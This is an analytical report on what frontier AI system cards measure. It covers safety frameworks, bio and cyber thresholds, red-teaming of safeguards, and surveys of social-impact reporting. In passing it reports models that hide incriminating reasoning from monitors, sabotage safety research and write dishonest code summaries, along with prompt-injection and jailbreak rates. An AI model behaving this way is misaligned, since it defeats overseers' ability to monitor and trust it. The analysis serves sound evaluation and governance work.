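# Which harms frontier AI system cards measure and which they leave out

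## What system cards and safety frameworks are, and how coverage can be judged

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes the tests it ran on a model before release and gives the results. The developer normally publishes it on release day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, call theirs system cards. Other developers use "model card" or "safety report" for much the same document.

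Few of the people who choose or regulate a model test it themselves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers and users rely on the results in the model's documentation, partly because reading them takes no computing power. Everyone else can therefore easily overlook a harm that the developer did not measure, at least until outside researchers measure it.

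### From two pages to three hundred

System cards began as much shorter documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group based mostly at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Their main worry was unequal performance. Commercial face-analysis systems had made more errors on darker-skinned women, and those errors were discovered only after the systems were in use. So they asked developers to report test results separately for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of those groups. A card would also list the model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test data and any ethical considerations. The intended readers ranged from engineers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The paper's two worked examples were a detector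 of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments.

Each of those models did one job, but a general-purpose language model does thousands, so the cards have grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, runs to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The emphasis has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has chapters on the handling of dangerous requests, attacks meant to defeat safeguards, health advice, false statements ("hallucinations"), misaligned behavior such as deceiving users, and how well overseers can monitor the model. These are followed by a long assessment of severe risks.

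Developers prepare system cards quickly and revise them after publication. SecureBio, a group that tests whether models can help with biological weapons, describes its schedule in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, sent first findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. As an example of revision, Anthropic corrected several figures that carried the wrong model's name two days after the Fable 5 card came out. A card can also depend on an older one. OpenAI issued its October 2026 document for GPT-6.1 Terra as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so anyone looking for a harm has to search both documents.

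### Safety frameworks, and how a card reports against one

The severe-risk chapters follow a separate document called the safety framework. It is the developer's standing policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, originally proposed the idea, and the first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

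Nine of the twelve use thresholds, levels of capability that oblige the developer to act. A threshold rests on a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm, by which steps, and what the AI would add. The wording of the threshold determines what the tests have to show. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quoted, a model is "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches High, and must also have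 them during development if the model reaches Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a matching structure. Its "Preparedness Assessment" covers the three tracked categories in turn: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI groups its biology tests by whether they bear on the High or Critical level. Sections on safeguards and threat modeling come next. The assessment results in a rating for each category. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models in the release were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also rated High for self-improvement, while its sibling Sol was below that level. The developer decides each rating by judgment from many results, not from a single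 test, and the rating has consequences under the developer's own rules, unlike an ordinary score.

The most common threats in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, each of which could plausibly lead to catastrophic harm. But companies choose which threats to include. METR's comparison found that Cohere's framework listed discriminatory outcomes and NVIDIA's listed unlawful discrimination "at-scale", while the versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed neither.

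### Five things a number in a card can describe

System cards and press coverage of them mix figures that measure different things, and readers easily assume that any percentage in a card measures danger.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a hacking test. The score measures what the model can do. It doesn't show whether an ordinary user could make use of that ability, and OpenAI had blocked exploit creation at launch.

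Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A model may be good at deceiving but rarely do it, or bad at it but try often. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore want evaluators to state whether a test measures capability or propensity. As an example of a propensity measure, the agency Digital Applied (2026) reported from the Fable 5 card that 4.6% of the model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These rates apply only to the cases tested, and rates in daily use will differ if the testers chose difficult cases.

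Some evaluations test how well safeguards hold by having the tester play the attacker. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Digital Applied reports that such attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The same model can also have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra protections in biology and cybersecurity on Fable. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early variant rarely refused SecureBio's requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one, and the variants with full safeguards had refused from the start.

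*Prevalence* is how often something happens in real use. OpenAI came close to measuring it with a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This still falls short of a public prevalence figure because the tasks came from OpenAI's own use, the model did them in a simulation, and "half as many" can't be converted to a rate without Sol's rate.

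*Damage in the world.* *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, held 869 incidents in January 2025. No developer can have such a count for a new model on the day it is released.

Most figures in system cards measure capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, which a developer can test before anyone outside has used the model. Measurement researchers make similar distinctions. *Position* (2025), which approaches AI evaluation as a social science problem, distinguishes capabilities, behaviors and impacts. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats "systemic impact" on society, the economy and the natural environment as a separate category that needs its own methods, because the evaluator has to study the setting as well as the model. For example, an evaluator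 would have to observe a clinic to learn how a chatbot affects care there, and would need a data center's location to learn how it affects a nearby water source.

### Four levels of coverage

A card can deal with a harm at four levels. At the highest level, the developer measures the harm *against a threshold*, as OpenAI does with biological weapons, and a high enough result triggers obligations. At the second, the developer *measures it without a threshold*. For example, OpenAI reports benchmark results for health advice in the GPT-6 Astra card, but its framework does not track health as a category. At the third, the harm is *mentioned only*, typically in a sentence saying that the model may show bias. At the lowest, the harm is *absent* from the card.

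Reuel and colleagues scored reports on a similar scale from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 results with enough detail to interpret. Unlike the four levels, their scale separates thin measurement from thorough measurement, but it does not consider whether a result obliges anyone to act.

Neither scheme grades the quality of the tests, so a harm can reach the top level with a poor test. Staufer and colleagues faced the same limit when they scored 20 evaluation reports for thoroughness. Under their rules, a report that disclosed and justified having had no review would earn full marks for review.

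Judging a harm "absent" takes the most care. A search for "carbon" will miss a paragraph about electricity, so reviewers have to search the full text for several wordings. The developer may also have reported the harm elsewhere. Anthropic published a separate Risk Report in August 2026, which the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* recommends reading alongside the September card. If a harm appears only in such a document, a buyer who reads only the card may be no better informed than if the developer had never reported it. But the developer has still disclosed the harm, which matters when judging its openness.

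### Left out compared with what?

Identifying what a system card omits requires a list of what it could have covered, and Reuel and colleagues note that no list of social impacts is widely accepted. Two lists are especially useful for reading cards.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, built theirs from workshops with thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government, and then refined it with thirty more researchers. Their list has two halves. Seven categories cover what an evaluator can examine in a "base system", one with no particular application yet:

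- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some groups
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labor of people who prepare data and moderate content

The other half concerns people and society, and depends on how and where people use the system. Its five headings cover people's trust in AI and their autonomy; unequal treatment and abuse; the concentration of power; jobs and creative work; and environmental damage and widening gaps in resources. Bias connects the two halves. A tester can measure stereotypes in a model's answers before release, but showing that they lead to discrimination in hiring, for example, takes a study of hiring. The first half is the fairer test of a card, since the developer has the model and the records. That half covers much more than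 the model's behavior. It includes facts about how the developer made the model, such as the electricity used in training and the pay of data workers, which test prompts can't reveal.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and classified them by cause and by type of effect. The classification by effect has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative defines on its page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Some subdomains, such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", describe the industry or the state, so it would be odd to fault a card for not measuring them. Shorter lists can leave out many risks. When the repository first appeared, with some 700 risks, even the fullest framework in it mentioned just 70% of them, according to FM magazine's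 *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*.

The same harm can be central to one list and missing from another:

| Harm | Solaiman and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Repository | Frameworks in METR's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Within "militarization, surveillance, and weaponization" | Subdomain 4.3 | Nearly all |
| AI pursuing its own goals | No category | Subdomain 7.1 | A few, as misalignment or loss of control |
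| Unfair discrimination | Base system; society | Subdomain 1.1 | Cohere and NVIDIA |
| Emotional dependence | Touched on under "overreliance on outputs" | Subdomain 5.1 | None |
| Energy and carbon | Base system; society | Subdomain 6.6 | None |
| Conditions of data workers | Base system | No subdomain of its own | None |
| Cost of building and running the model | Base system | No subdomain | None |

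A developer can cover every category in its own framework and still score poorly against another list. Reuel and colleagues used only the seven base-system categories and excluded joint evaluations with outside bodies on subjects such as biosecurity. Coverage of weapons, however extensive, would not raise a developer's score in their survey. That scope was reasonable for a study of social impact, but a low score does not show that a card is poor overall.

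Rao and colleagues show how much the choice of taxonomy affects the measured coverage of the same documents. They drew 2,863 distinct risks from model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can share a model, and sorted them by two taxonomies. Over 62% counted as representation and toxicity harms under a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, while the corresponding share under MIT's was 44%, largely because only MIT's has a category for technical failure.

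Rao and colleagues then compare the cards with the MIT repository and the incident database. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in the repository, but only 4% of recorded incidents and under 2% of the risks in the cards. The incidents suggest a larger gap in the coverage of malicious use, which accounted for over 22% of them, much of it fraud and manipulation, but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. However, the repository counts how often researchers have written about a risk, not how large the risk is. The database depends on news coverage, which, as they acknowledge, seldom includes slow and diffuse harms.

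## What current cards contain, and what surveys of many developers find

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published long safety reports in the autumn of 2026. Their headings overlap most on severe risks. All three have separate headings for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misaligned behavior. The reports differ more on manipulation and on ordinary conversations about sensitive subjects. The table matches headings from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

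| Subject | GPT-6.2 (November) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Gemini 4 Argon (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" | "CB evaluations" | "CBRN", which adds radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | "Cybersecurity Capabilities" | "Cyber" | "Cybersecurity" |
| Automated AI research | "AI Self-Improvement Capabilities" | "Autonomy evaluations" | "Holistic Assessment of ML R&D Risks" |
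| Misaligned behavior | "Alignment and Monitorability" | "Alignment assessment" | "Loss of Control" |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked category | "Malicious agentic influence campaigns" | "Harmful Manipulation" |
| Sensitive or dangerous conversations | "Model Safety and Behavior" | "Safeguards and harmlessness" | No such heading in the first 92 pages |

Google treats "Harmful Manipulation" as a category alongside weapons and cyberattacks, with its own threat models and an assessment against critical capability levels, Google's term for thresholds. The manipulation section is 15 pages long, compared with 12 for CBRN and 7 for cybersecurity. Anthropic covers influence campaigns in its chapter on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools.

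OpenAI moved its severe-risk chapter, "Preparedness", forward during the autumn. It was chapter 10 in the September card for GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-6.2 card it became part 2, ahead of "Model Safety and Behavior" in part 3, according to the section numbers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026). The September chapter on model safety covered dangerous requests, users under 18, agents and image inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 7 update for two smaller models, is organized similarly but adds a heading for a test called MentalHealthBench.

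The outline of Anthropic's cards changed less. The summary of its September 22 card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers severe risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests and agents in the same order as three weeks earlier. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that chapters 2 to 6 of the November card for Fable 5.2 also have nearly the same titles.

Page counts give a rough idea of what a card emphasizes. In the Fable 5.1 card, child safety, mental health and bias (which includes political even-handedness and elections) together take up about 13 pages. The alignment chapter takes up 49. Another 27 cover "model welfare", where Anthropic examines the model's preferences and apparent distress in case the model has interests.

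Google's report is narrower. Its second chapter describes safeguards, such as filters, account enforcement and restricted access. Its third, "Frontier Safety", begins with the severe risks in the table. Bias, child safety, mental health and privacy don't appear in any heading in the first 92 pages. But Google also publishes model cards for Gemini models, which may contain results on those subjects.

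Headings are a poor guide to what a card omits. The GPT-6 Astra card has no "Emotional reliance" heading, but OpenAI tested for it in the section on users under 18. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 summary that the model got worse at handling conversations about tracking and surveillance, a subject that would be easy to miss under a heading such as "Multi-turn testing results". A heading can also have little under it. The Fable 5.1 card has a "Crowd workers" heading, but Anthropic wrote only one paragraph there and gave no figures. No heading in that card names energy, carbon, privacy or copyright, but only a search of the text could establish that Anthropic left them out.

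The headings also show where the companies use outside testers. Google has a heading for independent external testing under each of CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic has such headings under autonomy, cyber safeguards and prompt injection, but not under child safety, mental health or bias. In the Astra chapter on alignment, OpenAI has separate headings for the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which both test models for misaligned behavior.

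### Meta, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Many other developers publish documents they call model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists 28 of them from nine developers. Three are from Meta, and the newest of those covers Muse Spark 1.3 and dates from September 2026. The index also includes August cards for xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and a July card for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

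The index has no card from Alibaba, but this is weak evidence that Alibaba publishes nothing comparable, because the index also lacks the Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon reports. Being listed also doesn't show that a developer tested for harm, because a "model card" can be a web page of benchmark scores and installation instructions or a report of several hundred pages.

### What 186 release reports contain

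Reuel and colleagues compared what developers report about harms outside the usual list of catastrophic risks by reading the documents and scoring them all in the same way. Between July and October 2025 they searched developers' websites for technical reports, cards, blog posts and press releases, and assembled release reports for 186 models.

They also collected 248 sources published after release. Of these, 211 were entirely third-party evaluations, 17 were developers' later reports on their own models, and 20 were developers' tests of their own models alongside other companies' models. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for the name of each kind of harm. They kept peer-reviewed work, added papers that team members knew of, and looked separately for public leaderboards.

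Annotators then scored each source's level of detail from 0 to 3 on the seven base-system categories in Solaiman and colleagues' list. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers adapted the scale so developers could earn points for describing their hardware or resource use. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items to check how well they agreed.

First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. An average below 1 means that developers often reported nothing. First-party reports also scored lower in all seven categories when the researchers used a regression to control for differences such as organization type and year.

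The sampling method probably explains part of this gap. A third-party paper on bias entered the dataset because it was about bias, so a high score for bias is unsurprising, whereas a release report could score zero in any category its developer had ignored. The averages are therefore good evidence that most of the detailed work on these harms is found outside release reports, but much weaker evidence that outsiders test any given model more thoroughly than its developer does.

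The 0.77 also seems to include results that developers published after release. The paper's quarterly averages for release reports alone, weighted by the number of models, come to about 0.56. Industry's average at release was also about 0.56, compared with 0.77 for academic developers and 0.36 for government bodies.

Developers differed widely. These are the average scores for some of them:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy | Environment | All seven categories |
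|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
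| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The last column also counts financial costs and data labor, and small differences mean little. DeepSeek scores slightly higher than OpenAI because it disclosed more about financial costs, where it scored 1.40 against OpenAI's 0.24. Without that category, OpenAI would lead 0.82 to 0.67. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence.

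Each score is an average over several years of a company's models, so it may not reflect the latest one. Much of Meta's score for bias comes from OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, early language models whose reports covered bias well. Reuel and colleagues found only vague mentions of bias for the most recent Meta release in the survey. The survey also ended before any 2026 cards came out. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, for example, has a three-page section on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of stereotyping. That section would probably earn the card at least a 2 for bias.

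Outside evaluators don't fill every gap in developers' own reporting. They concentrated on American models and then on Chinese ones, probably because those are the most widely used, so a less popular model can go without scrutiny from either its developer or outsiders. Evaluators also depend on developers for some information, such as how many people labeled the training data or what the computing cost.

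### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers are reporting less often and in less detail, particularly on bias and environmental impact. Their best evidence comes from following individual companies over time. Meta's reporting on bias became thinner from one generation to the next, and the researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

The quarterly averages are less reliable. The highest overall score, 1.64 in the last quarter of 2021, comes from two models. No earlier quarter had more than four models, and the busiest quarter of 2022 had only seven. The mix of developers also changes each quarter. The survey has 38 models from 2023 and 74 from 2024. If many of the additional models came from companies that write short reports, the average would fall even if no company had started reporting less.

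The final quarter, the third of 2025, also goes against the trend. The average for bias rose from 0.32 in the previous quarter to 1.09, and the average for sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36. Both were the highest since early 2023. But only 11 models came out that quarter, so the rise could be due to chance, like the earlier peaks.

Pooling the quarters into years, weighted by the number of models, gives steadier figures:

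| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Reporting on bias fell between 2023 and 2024, then leveled off. Reporting on sensitive content changed much less. Environmental reporting fell the most and was still very low in the third quarter of 2025. Because these trends differ, "declining" is too strong a description of social impact reporting as a whole.

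### What the scores leave open

The survey has no scores for catastrophic risks, so it can't show that developers test for catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. A fair comparison would need to score weapons tests and bias tests on the same scale.

The researchers also left out effects on people and society, such as lost jobs or damaged trust. Emotional dependence is not one of the seven categories either, so the GPT-6 Astra card would have received no separate score for OpenAI's emotional reliance tests for teenagers.

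The Foundation Model Transparency Index also compares developers, with a wider scope but less detail on harms. Reuel and colleagues report that the 2024 edition covered 14 models and used 100 indicators spanning the whole supply chain. It groups risk tests under broad indicators such as "unintentional harm evaluation", so readers can infer little from a company's total score about whether it tested for bias or for leaks of private data.

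Rao and colleagues counted the risks that developers named in cards on Hugging Face. A developer could name a risk in a single sentence, whereas Reuel and colleagues graded how detailed the reporting was. The results partly agree, as toxic or offensive output ranked high in both. Rao and colleagues also compared the named risks with recorded incidents, which revealed the gap on malicious use. Neither the survey nor the Transparency Index made such a comparison.

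### Bad results under reassuring summaries

Even when a developer measures a harm, a reader may not notice the result. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula summarizes a review by its Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS). The reviewers compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents but did not test the models.

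The reviewers' main criticism concerns safety regressions, meaning results worse than an older model's. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers also found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but the reviewers concluded that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and described the problem as industry-wide.

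"Seven times more likely" could describe a rise from a tiny rate or from a worrying one. On prompt injection, Digital Applied took figures from the same card that suggest the opposite, with attacks in coding succeeding less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. The two accounts may refer to different settings or comparison models, but a single verdict can't summarize everything the card reports about prompt injection. The review is also not fully independent of the larger survey, since Michael Riegler, who led the review, is one of Reuel's co-authors.

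The reviewers also complained that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. They objected that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination (test questions ending up in the training data) and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Even so, Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'.

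More recent summaries put at least some bad news near the front. OpenAI's September overview of GPT-6 Astra lists the model's reduced monitorability as one of seven main points. OpenAI said Astra could better control its written reasoning, which overseers read to catch misbehavior, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. The November overview reports a drop in the new models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly.

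The Opus 5.5 summary is closer to the pattern that the CAISS reviewers criticized. Anthropic begins its paragraph on harmful requests by calling the model "broadly comparable" to Opus 5, and only then reports that it regressed on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations. In the next paragraph, on agents, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. It ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

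## Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are measured against thresholds

Developers follow a fairly standard sequence for the severe risks in their safety frameworks. They write a threat model, test the AI model for the abilities that the threat requires, and judge whether the results reach a threshold. If they do, or if it is unclear, the developer adds safeguards, attacks them to see whether they hold, and decides who gets access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work roughly this way on biological weapons and automated AI research, and Google also does so on manipulation. Because the thresholds are written in prose, people at the company have to decide whether a set of test scores amounts to, say, "functionally substituting" for an expert.

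### CB-1 but not CB-2: a biological example

In its September 22, 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the first of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2.

A model reaches the CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

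Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5.5 partly on the results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which was released three weeks earlier. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model.

Making such a weapon takes many steps, most of which can go wrong, so Anthropic tested long tasks as well as single questions. For several tests it used an early "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would have hidden what the model could do. It also set a benchmark for each automated test, above which it would call the result notable:

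| Automated test | Level | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that would pass suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above it on both parts |
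| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

The CB-1 decision was fairly easy because Mythos 5.1 beat the benchmarks on the virology tests and Anthropic had already treated weaker models as CB-1 to be cautious. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the threshold. The poor DNA result had little effect on the decision. Anthropic plans to retire that test because the automatic grader can pass a design that would not work and reject one that might.

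The model cleared both automated benchmarks, and in one of its eight attempts at the RNA task, it predicted the sequences' behavior better than any of the 57 people who had taken the test since 2018. These scores alone might suggest that it also reached CB-2, but Anthropic regards the skills tested as necessary for designing a new weapon and far from sufficient, so the decision depended on human experts.

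The experts developed attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the model was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it was like consulting one of the world's best. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score whose description is closest to the wording of CB-2.

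The experts also reported that the model rarely had original ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It went along with weak plans, presented them too optimistically, and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge such errors caught them more often than users who did not. This is a good reason to doubt that the model can replace an expert. But the experts mostly used the helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that these faults are somewhat worse there than in the released model, which it says modestly lowers its confidence.

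One exercise suggests the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that generalists largely closed the gap in this scenario. The result is not conclusive, because there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and the specialists were not among the handful of world leaders that CB-2 describes. Still, it comes closer than any other evidence in the card to showing that a model can substitute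 for scarce expertise.

Mowshowitz quotes November results from the Mythos 5.2 card, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because readers can see the models improving from card to card but can't see how far they still are from the threshold.

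The CB-2 threshold has also changed. An earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the current wording is strictly harder to meet, because it counts only the replacement of rare experts and assumes that their scarcity is the only bottleneck that matters. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy itself but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research among the policy changes. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold may therefore not mean the same thing from one card to the next.

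### How biological testing has changed since 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the level then called ASL-3, so it applied the safeguards for that level. Its tests of the model included questions about bioweapons, short computational tasks and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research. None of these is in the list of chemical and biological tests for Mythos 5.1, most likely because short question sets no longer distinguished between strong models. The long virology tasks, the image questions and the DNA test were kept, while the RNA and virus-shell tasks and the crop-disease exercise are newer.

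STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, can be used to judge the newer cards. Under it, developers should explain how they built a test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people perform on it, and how the results shaped the final judgment. The Mythos 5.1 card does well on the first two. Anthropic gives time limits, computing budgets and the number of attempts for the RNA and virus-shell tasks. It includes human scores for the RNA task and the image questions but not for the virus shells. The card is still weakest on how the results shaped the final judgment, because Anthropic explains its reasons at length without showing how much weight it gave each result.

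### Safeguards, and how developers attack them

For a model at CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. For Mythos 5.1, it also restricted some legitimate but risky biology research, in effect hedging against being wrong in its decision that the model was below CB-2. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5.1.

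Anthropic says that once the relevant safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it means the public learns less about what the model can do.

Developers test safeguards by trying to break them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts designed to get harmful help with biology, violence or hacking. Half came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned more than how to recognize prompts like those it was trained on. A second test used attackers that adapt to Astra's answers over several turns. In this test, OpenAI counts a success only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Even a model that resisted 99% of attempts would get through 100 of them without a failure only about 37% of the time, if each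 attempt were independent (0.99 to the power of 100).

OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers its products also use. The results therefore cover only one of the protections an attacker would normally face.

Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts ranging from benign questions to topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Between October 6 and November 5, SecureBio tested models from ten developers. Most results barely changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which made it more useful to ordinary biologists. A system card published at launch would not show that improvement or a later change for the worse.

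### Cyberattacks

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026, a rating it had first given to GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI says the rating means that a suitably equipped model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and develop ways to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. It described the GPT-5.6 family, which came before Astra, as a "meaningful step up" in hacking ability but rated those models only High.

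Benchmark scores played a limited part in the change. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and, according to Android Central, 100% on ExploitBench. The perfect score shows that ExploitBench is now too easy to distinguish Astra from a stronger model. The ExploitGym score is hard to interpret without knowing which problems Astra solved, because a threshold about well-protected systems depends on the hard ones.

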